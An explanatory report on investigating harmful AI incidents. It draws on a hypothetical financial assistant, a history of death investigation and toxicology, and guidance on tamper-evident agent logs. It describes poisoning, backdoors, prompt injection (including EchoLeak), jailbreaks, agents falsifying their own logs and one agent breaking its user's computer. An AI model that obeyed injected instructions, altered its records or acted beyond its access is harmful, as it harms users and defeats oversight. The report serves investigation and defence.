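# Investigating AI incidents after harm: evidence, methods and independent examiners

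## What an investigation after an AI incident has to establish

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour caused or contributed to harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses the OECD's definition, which covers injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of legal rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could have caused such harm but did not is a near miss. After an incident, an investigation has to establish what the system did, why it did it, and whether that caused the harm.

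Baggili and Behzadan (2019), in *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, proposed the name "AI forensics" and gave it a first working definition: the scientific and legal methods for collecting, analysing and reporting digital evidence about failures in AI systems. AI safety research at the time concentrated on preventing failures. They argued that some would happen anyway, and that police and insurers would then need findings that would stand up in law. The name has since caused some confusion because, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) point out in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, much of the literature uses it for the use of AI in ordinary digital forensics, such as sorting the files on a seized computer. This report uses it to mean the investigation of AI systems themselves.

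### The financial assistant

Dehghantanha and Homayoun build their paper around one invented incident. A regulated financial advisory firm gives its clients an AI assistant that runs on another company's model. Over several weeks, the assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. The firm, the model's provider and an outside regulator each investigate.

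The assistant is built around a model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or generation. Here, both the input and the output are text. The output depends largely on the model's weights, which are numbers adjusted during the provider's training process over a great many examples. Companies often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job.

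At each step, ordinary software around the model, called scaffolding, assembles the text that the model receives. This text includes the system prompt (standing instructions that a developer attaches to every conversation), the client's messages and history, and passages from a retrieval store (a searchable collection of documents such as the firm's product sheets). The assistant is also an agent, meaning the model can act through software tools. If the model's output contains a tool call, a short piece of text in a fixed format, the scaffolding runs the matching tool, such as one that looks up an account or executes a trade, and returns the result to the model. Policy checks guard the assistant's transaction tool.

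A transcript contains the inputs, outputs, tool calls and any recorded reasoning from one run. Many models write out reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. Ezell and colleagues caution that this written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action, so it can mislead investigators, who will naturally look there first for a motive.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun give five plausible causes for what went wrong at the firm:

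- Someone poisoned the fine-tuning data with examples that taught the model to favour the product.
- Someone corrupted an entry in the retrieval store, so that false information about the product reached the model as if it were the firm's own.
- An attacker used prompt injection, hiding instructions in material that the model would process, such as an email or a web page.
- The provider updated the model, and the new version behaves differently.
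- The layer that authorises tool calls had a weakness and let through a transaction it should have blocked.

Their longer, general list of causes adds backdoors (trained-in behaviour that appears only on a trigger), jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), gradual drift, and the substitution of one model for another somewhere in the supply chain. It also includes the possibility that a model working as designed produced a harmful output without any attack. Investigators with a background in computer security may overlook this possibility because their usual cases involve an attacker.

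An AI incident can have several causes at once. A prompt injection succeeds because the system encountered malicious text and because the scaffolding failed to filter it out, and these two causes need different fixes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, uses "the chatbot hallucinated" as its example of an incomplete explanation. The underlying cause could be a poisoned dataset, a hostile prompt or a badly written system prompt, and a firm cannot tell what to fix unless it knows which.

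### Behaviour, cause and injury

In the firm's case, investigators can establish what the assistant did from its logs, if those logs exist. They can show which product the assistant recommended to which client, what text the model had received at that moment, and which tool call moved the money.

A full record of an AI system's behaviour may not show what caused it. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Google's model Gemma-3-27B, explaining a 50-line animation script, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers' software renamed the function's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", without changing the calculation, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts. The experiment showed that the names were causing the mistake, which someone reading only the transcripts would probably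 have put down to bad arithmetic.

Whether the behaviour caused the injury depends on the client's actions as well as the assistant's. The unauthorised transaction leads to a loss fairly directly, but bad advice does so only if the client acts on it. Even then, a client who bought the fraudulent product might have bought it anyway, for instance on a friend's recommendation. An investigator could prove that the assistant promoted the product to a hundred people, and why it did so, without showing that any of them lost money because of it.

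The early literature on AI forensics does not treat this last question separately. Baggili and Behzadan list five things to find out: the sequence of events, whether anyone acted maliciously, who is responsible, whether anyone could have prevented the failure, and where in the system it arose. Schneider and Breitinger (2020), in *Towards AI Forensics*, ask whether the AI system caused the incident and why. In their hypothetical case, a drone drops an object on a person. The injury is plain, and the investigator has to establish whether the suspect drone did it and whether someone had tampered with it. Those findings are enough in that case, but when the harm also depends on a person's own decision, as it does with financial advice, investigators need separate evidence that the system caused the harm.

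### Why the same request can give different results

Investigators can learn less than one might expect from running a current AI system again and watching what it does, mostly for technical reasons.

A model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out the steps. The model computes a score $z_i$ for every token in a vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Software converts the scores into probabilities,

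$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

and then draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The setting $T$, the temperature, controls how much chance enters. In a worked example with four candidate tokens, the favourite has a probability of 0.87 at a temperature of 0.5, but only 0.45 at a temperature of 2.

Random sampling may change only the wording of a chatbot's reply, but it may change which action an agent takes. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer-support agent in which a difference of a few tokens determines whether the scaffolding looks up an order or escalates the case to a human. The result of that action becomes part of the next input, so two runs that began identically can end very differently.

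Setting the temperature to zero makes the software always take the highest-scoring token, which removes the random draw but not all the variation. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He put one question about the physicist Richard Feynman to a model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The answers varied because servers process requests in batches whose size depends on the load. Batch size changes the order in which the chips add numbers, which changes the rounding errors. When he switched to routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers matched, but the model ran more slowly.

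Retrieval stores, databases and web pages outside the model also change from day to day, and no model setting can prevent that. Hydari and Iqbal conclude that an investigator can replay a harmful run, or come close, if someone logged the original context, the tool results and the settings. Otherwise the investigator has to run the system many times and measure how often the behaviour appears.

A rerun that does not reproduce the harm proves little. If an assistant misbehaves in one run out of a hundred, there is about a three-in-four chance that thirty independent reruns will show no misbehaviour. A rerun that does reproduce the harm is more informative, but it shows only that the system can behave that way under the test conditions, which may differ from those at the time of the incident.

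### How an investigation differs from audits, monitoring and debugging

Dehghantanha and Homayoun give three reasons for treating AI incident investigation as a separate discipline from the testing and record-keeping that AI companies already do. The investigation happens after the incident, its findings have to withstand challenge, and the investigator rarely has access to the whole system.

Model audits can be as rigorous as investigations, but they take place before release and look for what might go wrong, whereas an investigator has to explain one past event. Live monitoring supplies much of the raw material for an investigation, such as logs and measurements, but engineers keep these to run a service. They may have no record of who held a log file and what anyone did to it, and an opposing lawyer will ask for one. An engineer who is debugging can reasonably stop once restoring last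 month's version makes the problem disappear, without learning the cause, and may overwrite the evidence in the process. Baggili and Behzadan's workshop slides make the same distinction, with debugging and prevention on the technical side and liability, negligence and crime on the legal side.

Since 1993, US federal courts deciding whether to admit expert evidence have considered whether the method behind it has been tested, has a known error rate, has been published and peer reviewed, and is accepted by the relevant scientists. Baggili and Behzadan wanted AI forensics to meet those criteria.

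An incident report is usually a first account of what happened, and it may not contain enough evidence to explain why. EchoLeak, for example, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An email containing hidden instructions could lead Copilot to reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. Ezell and colleagues then tried to work out from the public advisories why the model had complied, but could not. The model may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's own requests, or it may have distinguished them and complied anyway. They write that investigators would need the activity logs, the model's reasoning and the change history of Copilot's defences to decide between these explanations. Public incident databases seldom contain this evidence because they draw largely on news articles and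 voluntary submissions.

### Three levels of access

The conclusions an investigator can draw depend heavily on their level of access, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels. White-box access covers the model's weights, its training data and the process that produced it. Grey-box access covers the deployment's logs, system prompts, retrieval store and record of tool calls, but not the model's internals. Black-box access covers only inputs, outputs and whatever else is visible from outside. In their example, each party has one of the three.

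| Investigator | Evidence within reach | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Provider (white-box) | Weights, fine-tuning data, training configuration | Poisoned fine-tuning examples account for the steering; high confidence |
| Firm (grey-box) | Logs, prompts, client history, retrieval store, tool-call and policy-check records | The suspect retrieval entry alone does not reproduce the behaviour, and the recorded policy checks ran as configured; medium confidence |
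| Regulator (black-box) | Reported outputs and whatever the firm hands over | The harmful behaviour is systematic, but its source could be the model or its inputs; low confidence |

By the time the regulator investigates, the provider has updated the model, and nobody can show that the version now available is the one that caused the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the missing safeguard model version attestation, meaning verifiable, time-stamped proof of which version and settings produced a given behaviour. The firm and the regulator are closest to the harm, but the provider tends to hold the evidence that best explains it. Much of the evidence the firm could have kept, such as the exact text the model received, disappears within moments unless someone has arranged to log it.

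Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge that these levels are idealised. A real investigator may have the weights but not the training data, or the logs but not the system prompt. The meanings of the terms also vary between papers. Schneider and Breitinger use "white-box" to mean that the investigator has the source code, and "grey-box" to mean that the investigator has a compiled model and can observe its memory use.

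There is more reason to doubt the confidence ratings. The case is invented, so the provider's success in tracing the cause is assumed, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun themselves describe the white-box techniques as indicators, not automatic proof. Real providers have struggled to trace causes. After OpenAI released an update in April 2025 that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company had complete access to its own system but could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, "may have played a part" in combination.

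Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI model the transcript of another model's behaviour and asked it to predict whether a particular edit to the prompt would change that behaviour. Some of the predictors could also use one of three tools that translate a model's internal activity into readable descriptions. None of the tools improved predictions over the transcript alone, although all three had helped in earlier studies where researchers had planted a hidden behaviour. This result covers only reading a model's internals, and white-box access also permits other methods, including experiments on the internals and a search of the training data. But the edits that revealed causes in this study were changes to the prompt, which require a working copy of the right version of the model but no access to its weights.

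A single confidence scale also mixes separate questions. If the fault lies in training, the provider is best placed to explain why the model favoured the product. The firm's logs are better evidence than the model's weights of what the assistant did on a given afternoon. In the report that closes the example, the firm assigns high confidence to the poisoned fine-tuning, medium to the route through the deployment and low to the behaviour seen from outside. None of these three claims is about whether the clients lost money as a result.

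## How death investigation and toxicology became forensic disciplines

A coroner is a local official who inquires into sudden, violent or unexplained deaths. American counties adopted the office from England, where it dates from the Middle Ages. As in the financial assistant's case, the task is to establish what happened, what caused it and whether anyone is to blame. In the nineteenth century voters elected most American coroners, who needed no medical training. Replacing them with examiners and methods that a court could rely on took decades, and parts of the United States have still not done it.

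### The elected coroner

*Medical Science and Criminal Justice* (Adler, 1921) describes the old system in Cleveland, Ohio, which kept it well into the twentieth century. Voters elected a coroner every two years but took little interest in the race, which was near the end of the ballot. State law barred the coroner from practising as a lawyer and set no other qualification, though by custom the parties nominated physicians. The county paid no salary, only fees of $3 for viewing a body, 10 cents a mile for travelling to it and 10 cents per hundred words of writing, with nothing extra for a complicated case. The county prosecutor decided which bodies got an autopsy.

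In the coroner's records for 1919, one cause of death reads "Could be suicide or murder", another "Could be diabetes or poison", and a third "Aunt said she complained of pneumonia, looked like narcotism." Adler lists some two dozen such entries, and nobody had performed an autopsy in any of the cases.

Cleveland's coroners were usually doctors, so Adler concluded that a medical degree was not enough of a safeguard. Adler thought the office needed someone experienced in pathology, the study of disease and injury in the body's tissues, whose job did not depend on elections. Adler also objected to the prosecutor's control over autopsies, because it tied the search for a cause of death to the prosecution's needs and budget.

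Poor handling could make good evidence useless in court. Some years earlier, a Cleveland murder prosecution had failed because someone was careless with a bullet. By 1921, the morgue's staff took care to be able to prove that a bullet shown in court was the one from the body. Lawyers use the term "chain of custody" for a written record of who held a piece of evidence and what they did to it.

### A test for arsenic

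Long before this, chemists had made arsenic poisoning much easier to detect. Arsenic was the most common poison of the nineteenth century, and in 1836 the English chemist James Marsh published a sensitive test for it. The analyst puts material from the body into a flask with zinc and acid, which react to give off hydrogen. Any arsenic in the material combines with the hydrogen to form arsine gas. When the analyst heats the gas as it passes along a glass tube, the arsine breaks down and leaves a dark, shiny film of arsenic on the cooler glass.

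The test was sensitive enough to detect the traces of arsenic that the zinc and acid often contained, so a careless analyst could find poison that had never been in the body. To prevent this, chemists first run a blank, meaning the apparatus without the sample, and go on only if no film appears.

In 1840 a French court tried Marie Lafarge for poisoning her husband. *The Making of Evident Expertise* (Carrier, 2021) describes how different groups of experts tested for arsenic four times, with conflicting results, before the court accepted that there had been a poisoning. Mathieu Orfila, the best-known toxicologist in France, did the last analysis and reported arsenic, and the jury convicted Lafarge. The court could make only limited use of a sensitive test while chemists could not agree on the result.

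Four years later the German chemist Carl Fresenius described the difficulty an expert faced. If a chemist used an older method and found nothing, critics would say that Marsh's apparatus would have found the arsenic. If the chemist used Marsh's apparatus and found arsenic, the defence would say that the method could easily mislead. A chemist who divided the sample among the available methods would hear that each portion had been too small for the poison to show.

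Fresenius wanted the state to prescribe standard methods, much as a pharmacopoeia prescribes how to prepare medicines. A court would then need to check only that the chemist had followed them. Other textbook writers thought this unrealistic because new methods arrived faster than any legislature could approve them. Carrier writes that the Marsh test did become a standard, but that chemists established it themselves.

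Toxicologists also favoured methods that jurors could follow. After 1848 most German states replaced secret, written criminal proceedings with public jury trials, and toxicologists worried about having to answer lawyers' questions on the spot. In 1852 the Viennese chemist Franz Schneider advised forensic chemists to present a poison in a form that anyone could recognise. Marsh's film suited this purpose well because jurors could see it. But a film from contaminated zinc also looked convincing, and jurors could not tell whether the chemist had run a blank.

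### Medical examiners

In 1877, Massachusetts separated the medical question from the legal one by abolishing its coroners. Physicians appointed by the governor, called medical examiners, took over investigating causes of death, and judges took over deciding who was responsible. George Magrath, a medical examiner in Boston, told Adler that the examiner's authority over the body was a main advantage of the system. The body's condition and surroundings often contain clues to how the person died, and only someone with the right training may notice them.

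The reform left gaps. The statute covered only a person "supposed to have come to his death from violence", so examiners had to interpret it broadly to include people who died suddenly or were found dead. In 1921, the law still required an examiner to get written permission from a district attorney, mayor or town official before performing an autopsy. Outside the Boston area, examiners were still paid by the case.

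New York City took almost forty years to follow. In 1915 its commissioner of accounts, Leonard Wallstein, published an investigation of the city's coroners, and Ptak (2019) reproduces part of the summary. Wallstein wrote that of the 65 men who had held the office since the boroughs merged in 1898, "not one was thoroughly qualified by training or experience". The coroners had considerable power, attracted little public attention and worked without supervision, which gave them easy opportunities for favouritism and extortion.

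A state law passed that April abolished the office from January 1, 1918 and created a chief medical examiner. Adler prints the text, which deals with most of the old defects directly:

- Police had to notify the examiner's office of any death from criminal violence, accident or suicide, any death in prison, any sudden death of a person in apparent health, any death without a doctor in attendance, and any death in suspicious or unusual circumstances. Citizens who learned of such a death had to report it too.
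- An examiner had to go to the body immediately, take charge of it, and write down the circumstances and the names of witnesses before leaving. Anyone who wilfully disturbed the body or its clothing without a written order committed an offence.
- The examiner decided whether an autopsy was necessary, and had to write the description of the findings while performing it.
- The chief had to be a doctor and a skilled pathologist, appointed from the civil service. The mayor could dismiss the chief only by giving written reasons and allowing a public reply.
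- The office had to keep indexed records, send the district attorney copies wherever there was any sign of a crime, and open the rest to the public.

Charles Norris, the first permanent chief, had no judicial powers. Magistrates and grand juries decided whether to hold or charge anyone, and Norris thought they did this faster and better than the coroners had. The new office was also cheaper, with a budget of about $127,000 for 1921, whereas the city's eleven coroners had cost about $170,000 a year in 1914–15.

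### Gettler's laboratory

Norris wrote in 1920 that New York's coroners had rarely obtained a chemical analysis, even in poisoning cases. His first hire was the chemist Alexander Gettler, and together they set up the country's first forensic toxicology laboratory, according to Linda Hall Library's *Connecting the Dots*. Household products of the time contained poisons, such as potassium cyanide in insect spray and morphine in creams for teething babies, and many packages had no warning or list of ingredients. During Gettler's time in the post, *Time* reported that police in almost any other big city still had to take a suspected poison to a medical school or a commercial laboratory.

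One of the laboratory's methods, which Gettler developed with a colleague named Tiber, measured alcohol in the brain. Russell and Thienes, in *Estimation of Ethanol in the Embalmed Brain*, give the first steps in a version that they modified. With the usual way of finishing such an analysis, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The chemist passes steam through a weighed sample of brain. Alcohol evaporates easily and leaves with the steam, which the chemist cools and collects as a liquid.
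2. The chemist heats this liquid for 30 minutes with sulphuric acid and potassium dichromate, in an apparatus that returns the vapour to the flask. The dichromate turns each molecule of alcohol into one molecule of acetic acid.
3. The chemist distils off the acetic acid and adds an alkali of known strength, drop by drop, until it has neutralised the acid.

The amount of alkali gives the amount of alcohol. If $c$ is the strength of the alkali in moles per litre and $V$ is the volume used in millilitres, the mass of alcohol in milligrams is

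$$m = 46\,c\,V,$$

where 46 is the mass of one mole of alcohol in grams. Suppose that 20 millilitres of alkali at 0.1 moles per litre neutralise the acid from 50 grams of brain. The sample then contained 92 milligrams of alcohol, or about 0.18% of its weight.

Dichromate reacts with substances besides alcohol, including some that undertakers use, so the method required fresh tissue before Russell and Thienes tried to adapt it to embalmed bodies. Massachusetts law helped keep tissue suitable for testing by forbidding anyone to embalm a person thought to have died by violence until a medical examiner had signed a permit.

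A laboratory can check a method like this on samples whose contents it already knows. For example, *Development and Validation of a Method for Alcohol Analysis in Brain Tissue* (2016) describes a modern counterpart to Gettler's test. Its developers obtained brain tissue free of alcohol and similar substances, and used calibrators (samples with known concentrations) to relate the instrument's signal to an amount.

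Calibration shows that a reading of 0.18% alcohol is accurate, but not how that much alcohol affects a person. For that, toxicologists need reference values, which are measurements from people whose condition they know from other evidence. These people should include some who were sober, some who were visibly drunk, and some who died of alcohol poisoning with no other likely cause. Toxicologists can then compare a new result with each group's values, but they need other evidence if the result falls where the groups overlap.

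A public office that examines all of a city's suspicious deaths is well placed to collect such cases. Under New York's law, an examiner recorded the circumstances and the witnesses' names before a sample reached the laboratory. Hektoen International credits Norris's department with standard methods for determining lethal concentrations of common industrial and household poisons. The department also found that workers at a Standard Oil refinery had inhaled lethal amounts of tetraethyl lead, a petrol additive. This finding led several states to ban leaded petrol briefly.

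### Levels that change after death

Reference values can mislead if the body has changed between death and sampling. For example, microbes can produce alcohol in a corpse, so a laboratory may accurately measure alcohol in someone who had drunk none. Research listed in *Postmortem Alcohol* recommends a form of gas chromatography, a technique for separating the substances in a vapour, that can also identify n-propanol. Microbes may produce this related alcohol too, so finding it can help to distinguish alcohol formed after death from alcohol the person drank.

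Many drugs move around the body after death, a process toxicologists call post-mortem redistribution. During life, some antidepressants and heart drugs build up in the heart, lungs and liver to much higher concentrations than in the blood. As cells break down after death, these drugs leak into nearby blood vessels. Blood from the heart can then contain several times as much of the drug as it did when the person died, so an ordinary dose can look like a fatal one. Toxicologists therefore prefer blood from a vein in the leg, which is further from these organs, and often compare it with a sample of liver. Even then, they may not be able to work out the original dose.

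A test for drowning had a similar problem. In a 1920 article, Norris mentioned comparing the salt content of blood from the left and right sides of the heart. Blood passes through the lungs on its way to the left side, so water in the lungs should change the salt level on that side first. But salt levels also shift after death in people who did not drown. A chemist could measure the difference correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion, and pathologists no longer rely on the test.

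### Charles Smith and the Goudge Inquiry

Much later, a series of cases in Ontario, Canada, showed how wrong a qualified doctor's conclusions could be when nobody competent checked them. For more than a decade, Charles Smith was the province's leading expert in pediatric forensic pathology, the investigation of suspicious deaths of children. After doubts about his work grew, five outside experts reviewed 45 of his cases. They agreed in all but one that he had carried out the important examinations. In 20 cases, however, they disagreed with the opinion he had given in his report or in court, and 12 of those cases had ended in findings of guilt.

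The province appointed the judge Stephen Goudge to lead the Inquiry into Pediatric Forensic Pathology in Ontario. In his *Commissioner's Statement on Release of the Report, October 1, 2008*, Goudge said that Smith had little forensic expertise and that Smith himself had called his training "woefully inadequate". Smith had gained his standing largely because nobody in Ontario had the training and experience to challenge him. The province had too few forensic pathologists for regular peer review, and Smith worked mostly alone. Goudge gave equal weight to failed oversight, saying that the mechanisms for holding Smith to account were inadequate and that the officials responsible did not use them properly.

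Goudge made 169 recommendations, including a law that recognised forensic pathology, formal training and certification, lasting funding, and a governing council to oversee the chief coroner's office. He wanted pathologists to "think truth" rather than "think dirty", meaning that they should not start by suspecting foul play and should follow the evidence even if it left the cause of death undetermined. He also called for a review of past convictions based on shaken baby syndrome, because medical knowledge about head injuries in infants had changed.

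The United States also has too few forensic pathologists. Well under a thousand work full-time, while the country has about 2,000 separate coroners' and medical examiners' offices. By the 1990s most states had replaced their coroners with medical examiners or adopted a mixed system, in which one county may have a medical examiner and the next an elected coroner. California kept its coroners, and in many of its counties the sheriff holds the post. The quality of an American death investigation therefore still depends partly on the county where the person died.

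### How far the analogy holds

Death investigation took more than a century to acquire its main components: a duty to report deaths, legal custody of the body, a qualified, salaried examiner, tested assays, reference data from known cases, and review by people able to disagree. An investigation of an AI incident needs an equivalent of each, though in some respects the AI investigator's job is easier.

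Fresenius's chemist could run out of sample, but someone who has a model's weights can copy them exactly and give every party to a dispute the same copy. Each party can then run the model thousands of times. Investigators can also change one condition and run it again, as Karvonen and colleagues did with the renamed parameters, whereas a pathologist cannot repeat a poisoning with the arsenic removed. These advantages depend on having the right version of the model and a full log of the original run.

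Custody of evidence is a much greater problem. New York made it an offence to disturb a body without the permission of the medical examiner, who had no stake in the result. After an AI incident, the most useful evidence is usually on the servers of the company whose product is under suspicion. This is like letting a hospital accused of malpractice keep the patient's body and decide who can see it.

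The company may also replace the model within weeks as a matter of routine. In some ways this is worse than decay. Changes after death follow patterns that toxicologists can study, which is why n-propanol is useful. An update can alter a model's behaviour without leaving a comparable trace, so an investigator cannot work backwards from the new version to the old one. A copy of the old version does not decay, but it is useful only if someone has kept it and can prove which version it is.

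Smith's cases are also relevant to the three investigations of the financial assistant. Only the provider could examine the model's weights and training data, so neither the firm nor the regulator could directly check the provider's explanation. Even better-qualified examiners at the regulator would lack the evidence needed to dispute it.

Reference data may be the hardest component to supply. Human bodies are similar enough that measurements from the dead in one city can help interpret a death elsewhere, even decades later. Investigators have less reason to expect findings from one AI model to apply to another, because models differ in design and training and may change substantially between versions. Few past AI incidents have a cause established well enough to serve as a reference.

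Researchers can create cases with a known cause by deliberately training a fault into a model, whereas toxicologists could not give people fatal doses. The closest equivalent in toxicology is adding alcohol to clean brain tissue, which shows whether a test can detect alcohol but not how much is fatal. Planted faults may have a similar limitation, since the tools Karvonen and colleagues tested helped with planted behaviour but not with behaviour that nobody had planted.

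## Keeping the records an investigator will need

Much of the evidence about an agent's action disappears within moments unless software saves it, so the people who build and deploy the agent have to decide what to record before anything goes wrong.

Ordinary logs often lack information an investigator needs. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a guide for engineers, lists three questions that can remain open after an incident even when every log worked: what input the model received, why it picked a particular tool, and whose authority it acted under. Darinor advises doing the recording in the scaffolding, because it handles every input before the model receives it and every tool call before it runs.

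### The record of one action

Suppose the financial assistant has just placed the unauthorised transaction. To explain that step later, an investigator needs at least:

- the full input, meaning the exact text the model received at that step, in its original order
- the system prompt and retrieved passages within that input, each with its source and version
- the model version and the sampling settings, such as the temperature and any random seed
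- the model's output, including its chain of thought if the provider makes that available
- every tool call with its arguments, the result or error that came back, and the outcome of any policy check
- timestamps from synchronised clocks
- identifiers for the user, the session and the agent
- snapshots, from before and after the action, of any files the agent could change

The firm may be unable to rebuild the full input from the system prompt, the client's messages and the document store, because the scaffolding selects passages from the store, shortens long histories and puts the pieces in order. Small differences in any of these steps can change what the model does. For retrieved passages, the practitioner's essay *When the AI lies to its own logs* also recommends logging the similarity thresholds, which determine how closely a passage must match the query before the scaffolding includes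 it. Without such records, an investigator may suspect a poisoned document but be unable to show that it reached the model.

The model name in the firm's settings may not identify the version, because providers often let customers request a model by a general name and then point that name to each new release. The firm should log the specific version that the provider reports with each response, although it cannot verify that report without model version attestation.

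The firm, the provider and the bank each keep their own logs, so differences between their clocks can put events in the wrong order. Suppose a policy check approves the transaction one second before the money moves, but the bank's clock is two seconds slow. The combined records will show the money moving first, and an investigator could wrongly conclude that the assistant had bypassed the check. Synchronising the clocks mostly prevents this, and numbering the steps within each run records their order without relying on clocks.

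An agent often acts through a person's account, so a bank may see only that its client logged in. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan, Carson Ezell and colleagues proposed agent identifiers, which show the other parties to an interaction that an agent is involved and which one it is. The identifier should lead an investigator to the company that deployed the agent and the person who authorised the task. If one agent starts others to do parts of a job, each needs its own identifier and a link to the agent that started it. Ezell and colleagues also recommend that developers record how the agent got into each account, for example with the user's password, with the developer's credentials or by opening an account of its own.

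In one reported case, an agent with remote access to its user's computer changed the system until the machine no longer worked. A list of its commands would show what it did, but the effect of a command depends on the files already on the machine. An investigator who wants to repeat the run therefore needs a copy of those files from before the run, along with the earlier state of other tools, such as the contents of a shopping cart.

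### Which records reveal which causes

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, and match each kind to the records that could reveal it.

System factors are faults in how a developer trained or built the agent. In May 2025, for instance, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company traced this to a change in the system prompt. A dated log of prompt changes would help an investigator find that cause quickly.

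Contextual factors lie in the task, the tools or the information available to the agent. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a customer-support agent that usually bases its advice on a customer's order history. When the order system limits the number of requests, the agent cannot see the history and gives generic advice instead. An investigator would see this in the tool's error messages but might miss it in the conversation alone.

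Cognitive errors are visible failures in observing, understanding, deciding or acting, such as when a coding agent overlooks existing code and writes a duplicate. The term describes the agent's behaviour and does not imply a humanlike mind.

| Record | Causes it can help to reveal |
|---|---|
| System prompt, scaffolding logs, system documentation and change logs | System factors |
| User's messages, retrieved documents and web pages, tool permissions, state and errors | Contextual factors |
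| Chain of thought, outputs and actions, timestamps and identifiers | All three |
| Model version, sampling settings, access to the model | All three, mainly by letting investigators reconstruct the incident |

Ezell and colleagues derived this scheme by reasoning about possible causes and applied it to one case, EchoLeak. Nobody has measured how often investigators with these records find the right cause. The scheme also seems too narrow in at least one place, because it links the user's messages only to contextual factors. Gemma-3-27B's misreading of the animation script was a cognitive error, yet Karvonen and colleagues found its cause by editing the text the user had supplied. A company that used the scheme to decide which records to discard might therefore lose important ones.

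### Logs that reveal tampering

A complete log is worth much less if the agent could have edited it. An attacker who can insert instructions into an agent's input can tell it to delete or falsify its own records, as *When the AI lies to its own logs* warns. An agent might also interfere with a log without any attacker. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), guidance from the US standards, signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agencies, advises developers to expect that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in the systems around them. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the US government's current term for advanced AI.)

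The scaffolding should send each log entry to a separate system, using credentials that the agent never receives. That system should accept new entries but reject requests to change or delete old ones. This protects the log from the agent but not from the company's administrators, who may have reasons to alter it after an incident.

A hash chain makes such alterations detectable. A hash function turns data of any length into a short value, and the same data always give the same value. In a hash chain, the software computes the hash $h_i$ of each entry $m_i$ from the entry itself and the previous hash:

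$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, m_i).$$

A toy version is easy to check by hand. Let each entry be the amount of a transaction, start from $h_0 = 1$, and use the rule

$$h_i = (37\,h_{i-1} + m_i) \bmod 997,$$

which means taking the remainder after dividing by 997. For a first transaction of $120, the hash is 37 + 120 = 157. For a second of $900, it is the remainder of 37 × 157 + 900 = 6,709, which is 727. Now suppose that someone later changes the $900 to $90.

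| Entry | Original amount | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $120 | 157 | 157 |
| 2 | $900 | 727 | 914 |
| 3 | $75 | 55 | 992 |

The change alters every later hash. An outsider who kept only the final value, 55, can recompute the chain and see that the log no longer matches.

The forger can easily defeat the toy rule by also changing the third amount from $75 to $135, which makes the final hash 55 again. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values and no known practical way to find a second set of data with the same hash.

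Even with a strong hash function, a company that controls the whole log can change an entry and recompute every hash after it. The company needs to deposit the latest hash regularly with someone it does not control, such as a regulator or a timestamping service. With hourly deposits, an administrator has at most an hour to rewrite an entry undetected. According to arksher, in *Can You Prove Your Log Wasn't Edited?*, most products sold as audit trails are only logs, with nothing that would expose an alteration.

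A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded everything it should have.

### Flight recorders and crash recorders

Aviation regulators, not airlines, decide what a flight recorder must capture. US rules list 88 measurements for newer airliners, including airspeed, altitude and the positions of the controls, and give the range, accuracy and sampling rate for most of them. The recorder must keep at least the last 25 hours of operation. Investigators therefore know in advance what the recorder should contain, whoever built or flew the aircraft.

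Investigators can lose evidence when a recorder's retention period is too short. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The plane landed safely, but its cockpit voice recorder kept only two hours of sound and recorded over the incident because nobody switched it off in time. Congress has since required 25-hour voice recorders on airliners.

Under the US rule for cars, manufacturers can choose whether to install an event data recorder, but any recorder they install must capture at least 15 items, including speed, braking and whether the driver wore a seat belt. The recorder continually overwrites its data until a crash or a similar jolt makes it save the preceding seconds. The original rule set this period at five seconds, with two readings a second, and a rule issued in December 2024 extends it to 20 seconds, with ten readings a second. Manufacturers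 must also ensure that a tool for reading the data is commercially available, so outside examiners can read it without the manufacturer's help.

AI agents have no equivalent of the flight recorder standard for aircraft. ASIS's *How to Set-Up Your Reasoning Forensics Black Box* proposes a permanent record of an agent's reasoning as well as its actions. But a chain of thought may not match the process that produced the action, whereas investigators can test how accurately an aircraft's altimeter measures altitude. A recorder standard for agents could more safely begin with the inputs, outputs and tool calls, which software can copy exactly.

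### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act is the most developed law on this subject, but its logging duties cover only "high-risk" systems and do not yet apply. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the system goes on sale, and let deployers, the organisations that use the system, monitor how it operates. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly data protection law, provide otherwise.

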